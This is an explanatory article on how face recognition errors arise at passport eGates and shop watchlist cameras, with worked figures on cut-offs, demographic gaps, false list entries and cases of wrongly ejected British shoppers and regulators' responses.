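### What moving the cut-off does

Raising the cut-off can only turn accepted comparisons into refused ones, so the false rejection rate cannot fall and the false match rate cannot rise. Lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the operator needs better pictures or a better algorithm. Grother describes the cut-off as how the system's owner implements a policy, so the owner is responsible for it even if the vendor suggested the number.

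The figures below are invented. They describe a lane used each day by 20,000 genuine travellers and two impostors. Each impostor carries a lookalike's passport.

| Cut-off | False rejection rate | Genuine travellers refused per day | Impostors accepted | Impostors let through per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.2% | 40 | 1 in 10 | 73 |
| 0.62 | 0.5% | 100 | 1 in 50 | about 15 |
| 0.66 | 1.2% | 240 | 1 in 200 | about 4 |

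Hanneke Bruin, who scored 0.61, would have caught her flight at the lowest setting. Raising the cut-off from 0.62 to 0.66 stops about 11 more impostors a year but refuses some 51,000 more genuine travellers, or 140 a day. Whether that is reasonable depends on the staffing of the desk behind the barrier. If an officer clears each person in two minutes, the stricter setting adds less than five hours of staff time a day. If the desk is empty, some of those 140 people miss their flights. An operator should therefore decide the cut-off and the staffing together, and revisit the cut-off when staffing is reduced.

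The table assumes look-alikes because real impostors choose whose documents they use. NIST's false match rates come from comparing strangers, so a rate of one in a million is a poor guide to whether a gate would accept a man travelling on his brother's passport. Identical twins, who make up about 0.7 per cent of Americans according to Grother, are even harder to tell apart. Criminals can also blend two faces into one photograph, a technique called morphing. An accomplice then applies for a passport with the blended picture, which resembles both people. A stricter cut-off is a weak defence against morphing and still adds false rejections.

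Cut-offs do not carry over from one product to another. NIST warns that their values depend on the developer, the algorithm and often the version. Grother illustrates this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 algorithm from NEC scored the pair 0.562, a failed match. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored it 0.4118, a strong match, because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers reach that score with that algorithm. After an update, a cut-off of 0.62 may be much stricter or much laxer than before, so the operator has to set it again.

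Some buyers never set the cut-off. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report, describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union ran members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition service. The service matched 28 of them to police photographs of other people. Amazon objected that the testers had used the default cut-off of 80 per cent, whereas its documentation recommended 99 per cent for police work. The test involved searching a list, but a passport lane can also be left on its default setting.

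### What NIST's tests measure

Developers submit algorithms to NIST, which runs them on large collections of photographs that the developers have never seen. To make the results comparable, NIST sets each algorithm's cut-off so that it produces a stated false match rate, then counts the false rejections. A vendor's false rejection rate means little without the false match rate at which the vendor measured it.

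The table gives results from the Federation of American Scientists and from Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, which covers NIST's March 2026 update. The last column applies each rate to 20,000 genuine travellers.

| Algorithm | Pictures compared | False match rate | False rejection rate | Refused of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best, January 2025 | Two good frontal portraits | 1 in 33,000 | 0.13% | 26 |
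| Best, March 2026 | Two police mugshots | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 500 | 40 |
| Best on mugshots | Visa photo and kiosk photo | not given | about 1 in 30 | 667 |
| Iris ID, ranked 112th | Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.08% | 216 |

The pictures affect the failure rate more than anything else here. Software that fails once in 500 attempts with mugshots fails about once in 30 when the new picture comes from a kiosk, where people look down or to the side. A buyer may get a result like Iris ID's from a product in the upper half of the field of more than 350 algorithms. That result is worse than the best mugshot result partly because border photos are usually worse than mugshots.

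Grother calls the conditions in which the software works reliably its "capture envelope". In his slides, the head can tilt by up to 8 degrees and turn or nod by up to 5. Light, blur, expression and anything covering the face can also put a picture outside the envelope. Turning the head further raises both error rates, so an operator cannot make up for a badly placed camera by moving the cut-off. Hanneke, half in shadow, was probably outside the envelope, and a lamp or a blind might have helped her more than a new algorithm.

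According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best false rejection rate in one-to-one checks of good portraits fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. That is somewhat slower than the halving every two years that NIST has found over several decades, which would have cut the rate by a factor of more than five. Operators benefit only if they replace their software. Grother lists the use of old algorithms as a risk and recommends contracts that provide for regular updates.

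### How errors differ between groups

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes the two errors to different causes. False rejections depend strongly on the picture. A camera can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and if nobody adjusts its height, very tall and very short people appear at an angle. False match rates vary between groups even when the pictures are perfect, because an algorithm may give generally higher scores to pairs of people from one group than to pairs from another. This can happen when the training data has too few pictures of the first group.

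False rejections differ relatively little between groups. NIST (2021) found them slightly more common for women but rare throughout. Age matters more. Grother's slides list children, long-term ageing, injury and very poor pictures as the main remaining causes of error. In one-to-many searches of air passengers' photographs, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men whose earlier picture was taken ten years before, when they were young teenagers. Those rates would overstate the misses at a passport lane, because some other algorithms did much better and a one-to-one check is an easier task. A young adult who carries an old photo is still more likely to be wrongly rejected.

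In July 2026 Britain opened its eGates to children of 8 and 9 who are at least 120 centimetres tall and travel with an adult. When Neal's inspectors visited, the minimum age was 12 and a trial for younger children was under way. In *8 and 9 year olds now eligible to use eGates*, the government estimates that 1.5 million more children will be able to use the gates within a year. Families will save time if most of these children get through, but the gates will also handle more children's faces, which Grother lists as a remaining source of error. A rise in false rejections would therefore not necessarily mean that the equipment had got worse.

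False match rates differ far more. One of Grother's charts shows results for one Innovatrics algorithm at a fixed cut-off, only for men aged 20 to 35. Two different men born in Poland matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two different men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. A Polish man and a Ghanaian man matched about once in a million comparisons or less. The nominal rate for the cut-off was one in 33,000, so among young Ghanaian men an impostor was about twenty times as likely to be accepted as that rate implied.

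The Federation of American Scientists reports that the most accurate algorithm in March 2025 made about one false match in 15,000 comparisons for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Among the ten best algorithms, the average false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. The most extreme comparison rests on small groups, so the ratio is even less certain than the two rates. Photographs labelled with the wrong name and differences between countries' cameras may also inflate the gaps. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is about 1.5-fold. That figure comes from a vendor and has no published data behind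 it, but it is a reason not to apply NIST's ratios directly to a particular airport.

At a passport lane these false matches are mainly a security problem. They make it easier for a stranger to travel on an elderly West African woman's passport, but they do not in themselves stop the woman from using it. NIST's explanation of searches suggests that she may even be refused less often, because a group that an algorithm gives higher scores gets more false matches and fewer misses at the same cut-off. She can be harmed later, if somebody has used her passport and she has to explain a journey she never made.

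False match rates differ between groups, which complicates the choice of cut-off. If an operator sets the cut-off by the average rate, some groups get much less protection than others. Raising it until even the worst-protected group meets the target makes the gate refuse more genuine travellers from every group. A buyer can ask the vendor for both settings and the false rejection rate at each. An algorithm with smaller gaps between groups reduces this trade-off.

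Progress on demographic gaps in error rates has been uneven since December 2019, when NIST published its report on such differences in the algorithms of the time. Error rates have fallen for everybody, so the absolute gaps have narrowed. If false matches fall from 2 to 1 per cent for men and from 4 to 2 per cent for women, the gap shrinks from two percentage points to one, but women still face twice the risk. The Federation of American Scientists examined the 20 best systems, which came from 12 companies. Of the eight companies that had submitted at least four versions, some greatly reduced the relative gap within two or three years, others did not, and for some it grew. Developers can evidently reduce the relative gap, so a buyer has grounds to ask for a product's record over several versions.

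### Tests with cameras and volunteers

In its tests, NIST compares stored photographs. When it published its 2021 study, Grother pointed out that the tests do not focus on cameras, although cameras have a large influence. NIST therefore recommends that airlines and immigration authorities test their own equipment on site.

DHS tests systems in conditions closer to a real gate at its Biometric Technology Rally, which it started in 2018. Volunteers walk through a mock checkpoint, and testers record separately whether the system obtained a usable picture and whether the software recognised the person. The 2019 course simulated boarding an aircraft. Biometric Update's *Tascent facial recognition excels at DHS 2019 Biometric Technology Rally* reports one participating company's claims of a 0.0 per cent failure rate, a 99.5 per cent true identification rate and an average of 2.7 seconds per person.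 Even if the system captured every face, that identification rate would leave 100 of 20,000 travellers unrecognised each day.

The 2022 rally tested small groups walking together among bystanders. Executive Gov (2023) reports that 575 people from 54 countries took part over 11 days, that the organisers combined four camera systems with ten algorithms, and that the camera usually caused the errors. Of the 40 combinations, 37 captured fewer than 1 per cent of the volunteers who had not opted in, according to IAPP's *Tests of biometric image systems show promise during DHS 'tech rally'* (2023), and some systems performed differently for different demographic groups. If a lane photographs the person behind the traveller, it compares the wrong face with the passport and wrongly refuses the traveller.

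A rally with 575 volunteers can reveal a high failure rate but is too small to confirm a very low one. If all 575 pass, the true failure rate could still be about 0.5 per cent, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of people tested. At an airport with 20,000 travellers a day, that could mean 100 failures a day.

DHS has also tested equipment that it already uses. Petersen (2025), in the Executive Gov article *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech*, gives an average success rate of over 99 per cent for DHS's fully operational systems. Petersen also reports that the testers found no performance problems for any demographic group at the units that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses to check identity documents.

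One prototype did worse, and it failed before the comparison. The TSA was testing a lane where registered travellers show no document. Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* reports that the matching worked well, but that the earlier step, which checks whether the picture contains a face at all, succeeded only 88 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on skin tone and on self-reported race, gender and age. A test of the matching software alone would have missed this. Because staff were present at the lane, the TSA could have them take the picture by hand, which added two or three seconds per person. It also planned to replace the faulty step.

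### From matching errors to referrals

*Facial Recognition at a Crossroads* (Israel, 2020), a report for the Canadian technology law clinic CIPPIC, distinguishes the false non-match rate, the technical name for the false rejection rate, from the operational rejection rate. The operational rate is the share of travellers whom the gate refers to a person for any reason, including travellers who are not enrolled in the system and those whom the law requires an officer to see. A third measure, the failure-to-acquire rate, is the share of attempts in which the system gets no picture good enough to compare. Israel counts these failures as part of the false non-match rate, whereas the DHS rally reports them separately. Two vendors who both advertise a rate of 0.5 per cent may therefore have gates that perform very differently, so a buyer has to ask what each figure includes.

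Israel imagines a system that could in theory verify the documents of 98 per cent of travellers but can process only 85 per cent of those who arrive. At 20,000 travellers a day, it would send 3,000 to an officer, only 400 of them because of matching errors.

Suppose that 20,000 genuine travellers use a gate. Matching fails for 0.5 per cent of the 20,000, and the camera gets no usable picture of another 3 per cent. The gate wrongly rejects 100 people after comparing their faces and sends 600 more to the desk without a comparison.

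| 20,000 travellers with | Matching failures | Capture failures | Sent to an officer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary rates | 100 | 600 | 700 | 3.5% |
| Three times the matching failures | 300 | 600 | 900 | 4.5% |
| Three times the matching failures and 12% capture failures | 300 | 2,400 | 2,700 | 13.5% |

The second row describes a group whose matching failure rate is 1.5 per cent, three times the usual 0.5 per cent. Its members meet an officer only about 1.3 times as often as other travellers, because capture failures, which are equally common for everyone in that row, outnumber matching failures. The third row also raises the group's capture failure rate to 12 per cent, the worst figure from the TSA prototype, and its members then meet an officer almost four times as often as other travellers. An audit limited to the matching software would find the same threefold difference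 in both rows and miss most of the disadvantage in the third.

Britain does not publish how often its eGates accept or reject travellers. In an undated parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*, the ministry declined to give monthly eGate failures, saying that it does not comment on the performance of border systems, but said that incidents affecting the availability of gates were falling. The ministry also withheld acceptance and rejection rates from a travel blogger who asked for data under freedom of information law. Economy Class & Beyond's *Investigation UK ePassport gates some interesting numbers and interesting data withheld* (2019) quotes its acknowledgement that releasing figures on unsuccessful transactions would inform public debate.

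Gate managers also lack good data. Neal found that its quality had apparently fallen since a new computer system was introduced, and recommended giving local teams information on trends in the reasons for referral. Without that information, a manager who sees 700 people at the desk cannot tell whether to clean a camera, change a cut-off or correct a database. Neal's inspectors also saw the referral desks at Heathrow empty for a significant period.

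### Whether accuracy will make challenges unnecessary

A vendor can make a serious case that better software will solve the problem of contesting refusals. If false rejections keep falling threefold every five years, the 100 matching failures a day in the example become about 33 after five years and 11 after ten. One officer could deal with 11 people between other tasks, and the operator could spend its money on updates and lighting instead of appeal forms. Better accuracy does help refused travellers, since an officer can give each person more time with 11 cases than with 100.

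Eleven false rejections a day is still about 4,000 a year at one airport. Israel calculated that a 2 per cent error rate, applied to all travellers entering Canada, would produce thousands of false results a day, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that operators tend to use accurate systems more widely, which can raise the total number of errors. Most of the people refused would also still be genuine. With two impostors and 100 false rejections a day, about 98 per cent of the people the comparison refuses are who they claim to be, and with 11 false rejections, about 85 per cent still are. An officer who takes the red light as evidence of fraud will be wrong in most cases, and the better the gate's reputation, the more tempting that mistake becomes. Israel warns that border officials trust face recognition more than its real accuracy justifies.

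An average rate also doesn't show how refusals are spread across travellers. Take a commuter who crosses the border 40 times a year at a gate with a false rejection rate of 0.5 per cent. If errors are random, she has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one refusal in a year, since 1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18. Suppose instead that the gate always fails for one traveller in 200, because of an old photo or an injury, and never for anyone else. The daily total would still be 100 and the operator's statistics would look the same, but a commuter in that group would be refused all 40 times. Real gates probably fall somewhere between these cases. A passport photo stays the same for years while its owner ages, so one failure makes another more likely. To find the people who are repeatedly refused, an operator has to count refusals per passport as well as per crossing. A new photo or a standing exemption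 from the automated check would help them more than an override at every crossing.

In the example, a perfect matching algorithm would eliminate the 100 matching failures, but 600 of the original 700 people would still go to the desk. The British guidance for travellers, *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, last updated in November 2026, groups the common reasons for referral under seven headings, and only one of them, "identification error", mainly concerns the comparison of faces. The others include damaged chips, faults in the gate, missing permission to travel and checks on a child's relationship to the accompanying adult. Border Force says it may not always be able to explain a referral in detail, for reasons of national security, so a traveller stopped because of a record may learn nothing, whereas an officer could tell Hanneke that her photo was too dark.

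A gate can refuse the same person repeatedly because of database records, however well the camera works. Neal found that many referrals concerned past applications to stay in Britain, particularly by EU nationals. Some people had since received permission, but the gates still referred them because old entries remained in the ministry's systems. In 2019 Biometric Update's *UK dependence on biographic info causing delays at biometric airport eGates* relayed a Guardian report about innocent travellers whose names resembled those of criminals in the ministry's databases. The gates kept rejecting them, and a new passport did not help because it carried the same name.

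## Running a watchlist at a shop or venue door

At a door with a watchlist camera, software compares each shopper's face with every face on the list and alerts staff if the highest score passes the cut-off. Otherwise the shopper walks in, usually without noticing the search. The list is the only basis for refusing a shopper, because she has claimed no identity and shown no document. By contrast, a traveller whom an eGate rejects because of an old database entry still has a passport that proves who she is.

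An operator refuses the right person only if the person on the list did what the entry describes, the visitor is that person, and staff stop that visitor rather than someone nearby. Tests such as NIST's cover only face comparison.

Many well-documented cases come from British shops, mostly involving one supplier, Facewatch. More than 125 retailers use its system, including B&M, Home Bargains and Sports Direct, according to Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026).

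### From a shop's report to an alert

Much of what outsiders know about the list comes from a complaint that the campaign group Big Brother Watch sent to the ICO in 2022 about Southern Co-op, a supermarket chain. Fortune (2022) reported the group's claim that the chain was adding customers to secret watchlists "with no due process". A blog essay, SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), summarizes how the list worked according to the complaint, though some details may have changed since.

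Each subscribing shop appoints staff and security guards who may upload incident reports. Most entries come from shops, but police forces with a formal agreement can also add people, and Facewatch draws on public appeals by the police and the charity Crimestoppers. An entry holds a photograph, the date of the incident, a short summary and the person's name if the shop knows it. The uploader needs a reasonable suspicion, usually based on a still from the shop's cameras and an employee's memory. The user guide allowed reports of incidents up to two years old. Categories included verbal abuse, "urban explorer" and "other", none of which has to be a crime. Big Brother Watch (2025) points out that a person can be listed without having been investigated or convicted, and according to SmarterArticles nobody tells the person about the entry.

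Facewatch then shares the entry with other subscribers nearby. According to the complaint, the radius was eight miles in London (about 200 square miles) and 46 miles in very rural areas (about 6,600 square miles). A single report can therefore bar someone from most of the discount shops in their district. The shops that receive the entry know nothing about the incident beyond the photograph and a line of text. Each shared entry also lengthens the list, which raises every other visitor's risk of a false match.

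Nick Fisher, Facewatch's chief executive, said in 2022 that the company kept pictures of ordinary shoppers for five days and pictures of repeat offenders for one year after their last offence, down from two years. A second mistaken report would therefore restart the year for someone who had been wrongly reported before.

When a camera finds a match, two algorithms check it in sequence and a person reviews it. Sainsbury's, Britain's second-largest supermarket chain, says a trained manager in the shop also looks at every match. An employee then has to walk the aisles with the picture and compare it with customers' faces to find the right person, and no published accuracy figure covers this last comparison.

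Stan (2026), in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*, reported that Facewatch also plans to notify police about four seconds after a flagged shopper enters. SmarterArticles says this would apply to the most serious entries. Four seconds is too short for anyone in the shop to check the match. In October 2026 the company began testing Facewatch Live, which compiles incident reports, camera footage and witness statements into case files for police forces. It has not named the forces. A shopper with a false entry may then have to persuade the police as well as the shop that the entry is wrong.

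### Where the errors arose

The table sorts six cases by the point at which the process failed, as far as the companies' statements and the shoppers' own enquiries show.

| Person | Shop and date | Where the error arose | How the person got an answer | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byron Long | B&M, Cardiff, April 2025 | False list entry | Obtained the camera footage | £25 voucher, refused |
| Warren Rajah | Sainsbury's, Elephant and Castle, January 2026 | Staff stopped the wrong person | Sent Facewatch his passport and a photo | £75 voucher |
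| Ian Clayton | Home Bargains, February 2026 | False list entry | Requested his data | Not reported |
| Matt Arnold | Sainsbury's, East Dulwich, August 2026 | Staff mishandled an alert | Head office contacted him the next day | Apology |
| Oleh Sinkevych | Sainsbury's, Canada Water, October 2026 | Staff stopped the wrong person | Sainsbury's apologised | £150 voucher, refused |
| Monia Indge | Sainsbury's, Bromley, November 2026 | Staff stopped the wrong person | Days of enquiries, apology after ten days | £150 voucher, refused |

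Rajah was not on the list. The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error* reports that the camera had flagged somebody else in the shop at the same time. SmarterArticles describes a human check in which one employee looked back and forth between a phone and Rajah's face, then nodded to her colleagues, who told him to leave and took his shopping.

Arnold had scanned his shopping and loyalty card at a self-service till and was waiting for someone to approve his alcohol when managers told him they could not serve him because of an incident earlier that week. Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged* quotes Facewatch as saying that it sent a correct alert and that the shop then made an error in handling and communicating it. Sainsbury's agreed. In November, Facewatch gave the same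 explanation for the Sinkevych and Indge cases, but by then it also accepted some responsibility for making the human check work.

This explanation is plausible but comes from the two companies involved. Facewatch markets its software as accurate, so it gains if the blame falls elsewhere. Sainsbury's has less reason to protect its supplier at the expense of its own staff, but it is also putting the system into many more shops.

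The two pictures behind an alert, one from the door and one from the watchlist, would show which error caused a wrongful refusal. If the software made a false match, the pictures show the refused shopper and a stranger. If staff approached the wrong customer, both pictures show somebody else. If the watchlist entry is false, both show the refused shopper, and only the accusation is wrong. A shop that keeps both pictures for every refusal can identify its error within minutes, and a regulator can check the finding without publishing anyone's face.

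Long's case is the clearest example of a false entry. Staff told him in front of other customers that he had stolen goods worth £75 on 9 April, three weeks earlier. Shipton (2026), in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*, reports that the footage showed him paying £7 for cat treats. Facewatch said that its users must confirm the accuracy of what they submit, and that it had suspended the user responsible. It is unclear why that person made the entry, but Biometric Update suggests that staff may have confused his purchase with another transaction. The camera had recognised Long correctly, and the footage that cleared him dated from the day of his purchase. He would not have been on the list if a second employee had had to watch it before the entry went live.

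Clayton's record wrongly linked him to a shoplifting incident. In another case, a 64-year-old woman filed a legal complaint after Home Bargains accused her of stealing paracetamol worth less than £1, according to Big Brother Watch's *My mum is "scared to go shopping alone"* (2025). Some false entries may be deliberate. Big Brother Watch's *The Guardian* (2026), a summary of that newspaper's investigation in May, cites a former security guard at a shop with Facewatch who said that shops had listed innocent people for "malicious reasons". This is one person's testimony, but the system would allow such entries because the person who makes an accusation also confirms its accuracy.

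More accurate face recognition makes a false watchlist entry more harmful to the person listed. If a local list has 2,000 entries and 1 per cent of them are false, 20 innocent people are on it. An algorithm that never misses a listed face will flag them on every visit to every shop that shares the list, whereas a less accurate one would sometimes miss them and let them shop.

None of the six cases is a confirmed false match, but an earlier case may have been a false match. In 2024 the BBC reported that staff at a Home Bargains shop in Manchester had searched and ejected a 19-year-old woman less than a minute after she came in to buy chocolate, and that Facewatch later admitted an error to her. The company did not say publicly what kind of error it was.

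An accurate list can also be open to challenge. In late 2022, staff at Radio City Music Hall in New York turned away Kelly Conlon, a lawyer who was accompanying her daughter's Girl Scout troop. The owner, Madison Square Garden Entertainment, had barred lawyers from firms that were suing its companies, and it identified her through its cameras. She did not work on her firm's case. Rechecking the face match would not have helped her, because she objected to the owner's rule.

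### How refused shoppers cleared their names

Staff usually gave the refused person no reason and pointed to a poster. Rajah told the radio station LBC that he had never heard of Facewatch when managers told him to email it (Paul, *Sainsbury’s apologises after kicking innocent man out of supermarket*). Clayton rang the number on the poster and heard a recording saying that the company did not take calls. He had to send an email and then formally request his data to learn what the record contained. A security team directed Indge to a code on a poster that led to Facewatch's website (Thakur, 2026, *Why was a Sainsbury's shopper banned for life?*). Indge, who has terminal cancer, spent several days on enquiries to two companies.

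This route led the four Sainsbury's customers to the wrong organisation. Facewatch can establish whether somebody is on its list, but only the shop's staff know whom they meant to approach, and they had the alert on a phone while the customer was still there. Rajah sent Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photograph, and it confirmed that it had no record of him, but nobody should have suspected him to begin with.

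Facewatch asks applicants for proof of identity because otherwise a stalker or an employer could send in someone's photograph and find out whether that person was on the list. It says it deletes the documents once the applicant has proved their identity. Entries often have no name, so for many applicants the search relies on the photograph, and the passport only confirms that the applicant is the person in it. When staff confuse someone with a person on the list, the shop could spare that person this procedure by checking the alert again before that person leaves.

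When a customer complains, Sainsbury's asks Facewatch to stop sending alerts to that branch while it investigates, and it may retrain staff. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* describes this happening in Arnold's case. But the remedy applied only to that branch, and within three months staff at two other Sainsbury's branches had made what the companies describe as the same mistake.

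Nobody knows how many people give up. Big Brother Watch said in May 2026 that 21 wrongly flagged people had been in contact with it over the previous year. That is a minimum for the number wrongly flagged, since most refused shoppers have probably never heard of the group, and someone who accepts a voucher has little reason to write to it.

### What "99.98 per cent accurate" could mean

Facewatch and Sainsbury's both give the system's accuracy as 99.98 per cent. Neither publicly explains what the percentage measures, and the answer matters a great deal. For example, a shop might have 5,000 visitors a day, two of whom are on the list and trigger a correct alert.

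| What the 0.02% counts | False alerts in this shop | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts among all visitors | 1 a day | 1 in 3 |
| False alerts among all alerts | 1 in almost seven years | 1 in 5,000 |

If the percentage is measured per visitor, a manager who trusts it will eject an innocent customer every day. The risk to each shopper would still look small. Someone who shops twice a week has about a 2 per cent chance of a false alert in a year if errors are random, but a much higher chance if she resembles somebody on the list.

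With a list of 2,000 faces, that reading also implies one false match in ten million comparisons. Good algorithms can reach that rate on clear portraits, but shop cameras film moving people from above, and the watchlist picture may itself be a frame from a ceiling camera.

If Facewatch's figure of one error in 5,000 is a rate per alert, the software is very reliable. *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (Carroll, 2026) reports that Facewatch sent over 50,000 alerts in April 2026. At that rate, about ten of them would have been false, compared with nearly 17,000 if one alert in three were false. SmarterArticles notes that the one-in-5,000 figure is the company's own judgement of its matches and that no outside auditor has checked it against a standard benchmark.

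A 2024 trial in New Zealand shows how much a face recognition system's error rate depends on whether it is measured against alerts or scans. Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket co-operative, ran the system in 25 shops, and the country's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, published the counts in June 2025. The cameras made 225,972,004 scans, with many people scanned more than once, and produced 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 alerts as correct, and the other 534, or 31 per cent, were unconfirmed. If all 534 were errors, the system would still be 99.9998 per cent accurate when measured against scans. Some may have been correct matches that staff could not verify, so 31 per cent is an upper estimate of the share of alerts that were wrong. Even half that share would be a reason for staff to double-check alerts.

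Neither reading covers whether the accusation is true. Long's face matched Long's entry, so his alert counts as a success. Facewatch says the alerts that preceded the ejection of Rajah, Arnold, Sinkevych and Indge were also correct. All five people could have had the same experience even if the software were 100 per cent accurate. A buyer should therefore ask for three more figures: the share of entries found to be false on review, the share of alerts that staff confirm, and the number of people staff approached by mistake.

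### Whether the cameras reduce theft and violence

Police in England and Wales recorded about 530,000 shoplifting offences in the year to March 2025, a fifth more than the year before, and Paul cites a British Retail Consortium figure of 2,000 incidents a day of violence and abuse against shop workers. A guard cannot remember hundreds of faces, and a cashier has good reason to want a warning when someone who threatened them returns. An accurate list can also protect other customers, because guards without one follow people on a hunch.

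In September 2025, Sainsbury's began an eight-week trial of facial recognition at two branches, in Sydenham and Bath. *Sainsbury’s rolls out facial recognition to more stores after crime falls sharply* (Sledge, 2026) reports a 46 per cent fall in recorded theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour. The company also said that 92 per cent of the offenders it identified had not come back. By July 2026 the reported figure was 90 per cent, according to *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (SC Media, 2026).

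The 46 per cent fall is hard to judge without the number of incidents. Falls from 13 to 7 and from 1,300 to 700 are both 46 per cent, but only the first could easily be chance. If the company chose branches that were having an unusually bad spell, incidents would probably have declined anyway. Staff learning a new system may log incidents differently, and some thieves may have moved to nearby shops. Comparing the results with those from similar branches without cameras would have helped to separate these effects.

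The same cameras presumably supply the figure for people who did not return, so it would include a thief who came back in a hood and escaped recognition. It would also include an innocent person on the list who was too humiliated to return. Long has not been back to the B&M shop, and he would appear in its statistics as a deterred offender.

The Foodstuffs trial offers better evidence because it compared the 25 shops that had cameras with others that did not. An independent evaluation estimated that serious harmful behaviour, such as assault, fell by 16 per cent. This benefit is much smaller than the one Sainsbury's reports, although the two companies counted different things. Webster accepted that the system had reduced harm. A 16 per cent fall still matters to shop staff, and it is a realistic estimate of the benefit an operator may weigh against scanning every customer.

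British retailers have expanded facial recognition without waiting for a comparison of this kind. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026) reports that Sainsbury's had the system in seven shops in January 2026 and in 55 by July, when it announced up to 150 more before Christmas. Going from 7 shops to about 200 would multiply the opportunities for error almost thirtyfold, so more reported cases are likely even if staff make no more mistakes per alert than before. Too few cases are known to tell whether staff are making more.

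Tesco has chosen a different design. According to Big Brother Watch's *Daily Mail* (2026), a note on that newspaper's November report, Tesco will use "non-live" face recognition across 3,000 shops, together with a crime-reporting platform called Auror. This kind of system searches recorded pictures after an incident and sends no alert when somebody walks in. Staff have time to compare the pictures properly, and nobody has to abandon their shopping because an employee glanced hurriedly at a phone. A wrong result could still lead to an accusation on a later visit, and customers are even less able to see a search of stored footage than a camera at the door.

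### What the British regulator found

The ICO examined Facewatch before most of these cases happened. In its letter closing the investigation, the ICO (2023) recalled its February 2022 assessment that Facewatch had failed to balance its own and its subscribers' interests against people's rights. It listed eight provisions, which covered lawfulness, fairness and transparency, limits on the purpose and duration of storage, the legal basis for the processing, biometric data, data about offences, and the rights of children.

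The ICO agreed that preventing crime was a legitimate interest and that the law allows the use of biometric data for it. Facewatch cooperated and sent further information in March and November 2022. The ICO then decided that it did not need to take regulatory action, and it welcomed steps that the company had taken or was going to take. Those steps are blacked out in the published letter, so a shopper cannot check whether the company kept all of its commitments. The ICO did say in a public statement at the time that Facewatch would concentrate on repeat offenders and serious offences and would keep vulnerable people off the list.

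The letter ended with a warning that the ICO would reopen the matter if it received reports of further incidents. Long complained, and by February 2026, more than nine months after staff threw him out, the ICO had confirmed to him that it was seeking information from B&M and Facewatch. Sinkevych has also complained. The ICO's advice to shops has stayed broad. After Rajah's case, it said that face recognition had clear benefits in preventing crime, and that retailers should weigh the risk of misidentification and have robust procedures to keep their information accurate. Its earlier guidance on biometric recognition also applies to shops, but a broad duty of accuracy does not establish how much evidence a cashier needs before adding somebody to a list that dozens of other shops will use.

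### How New Zealand, Australia and the United States responded

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner found that the Foodstuffs trial complied with the country's privacy law, largely because of its safeguards. Facewatch's network, as the 2022 complaint described it, did not have those safeguards.

| | Facewatch, as described in 2022 | Foodstuffs trial, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes on the list | People a shop reasonably suspects of crime or disorder | People involved in seriously harmful behaviour, especially violence |
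| Sharing between shops | Automatic, within a radius | None |
| Children | Among the ICO's concerns | Nobody under 18 |
| Check before staff act | Two algorithms and a reviewer, then shop staff | Two trained employees must agree |

The co-operative also raised its cut-off during the trial, from 90 to 92.5 per cent, and deleted almost all scans within a minute. Even so, in April 2024 staff at a shop in Rotorua mistook Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman, for a thief they had banned, and did not accept the identification she offered. Foodstuffs called it human error, the same explanation Sainsbury's would give two years later. Because the shops did not share their lists, a false entry at one shop could not have affected a customer at another. Webster said the co-operative should make further improvements before using the system permanently or in more shops.

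In Australia, the dispute was over whether a shop may scan everyone's face to find the few people on a watchlist. Bunnings, a hardware chain, used face recognition in 63 shops in Victoria and New South Wales between 2018 and 2021. Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind ruled in November 2024 that the company had unlawfully collected sensitive information without consent, probably from hundreds of thousands of people. Bunnings appealed, arguing that repeat offenders caused most of its incidents and that it took only milliseconds to delete the faces of people who were not on the list.

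On appeal in February 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal held that Bunnings had been entitled to use the technology without consent for the limited purpose of fighting serious retail crime and protecting staff and customers from violence. It upheld the findings that the company had not properly told customers about the scanning and lacked adequate privacy practices. The tribunal thus accepted the retailers' main argument, but on the evidence of one company with a serious problem and a narrow use. The finding on notice matters more to a refused shopper, who won't know what to challenge unless she knows that a camera compared her with a list.

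The strongest evidence of false matches by software comes from the United States. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020. In a complaint of December 2023, the FTC alleged that the system had generated thousands of false matches. Over five days, it produced more than 900 alerts for one watchlist picture in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles, more than one person could have visited in that time. Employees followed, searched and accused customers, and one searched an 11-year-old girl. False alerts were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

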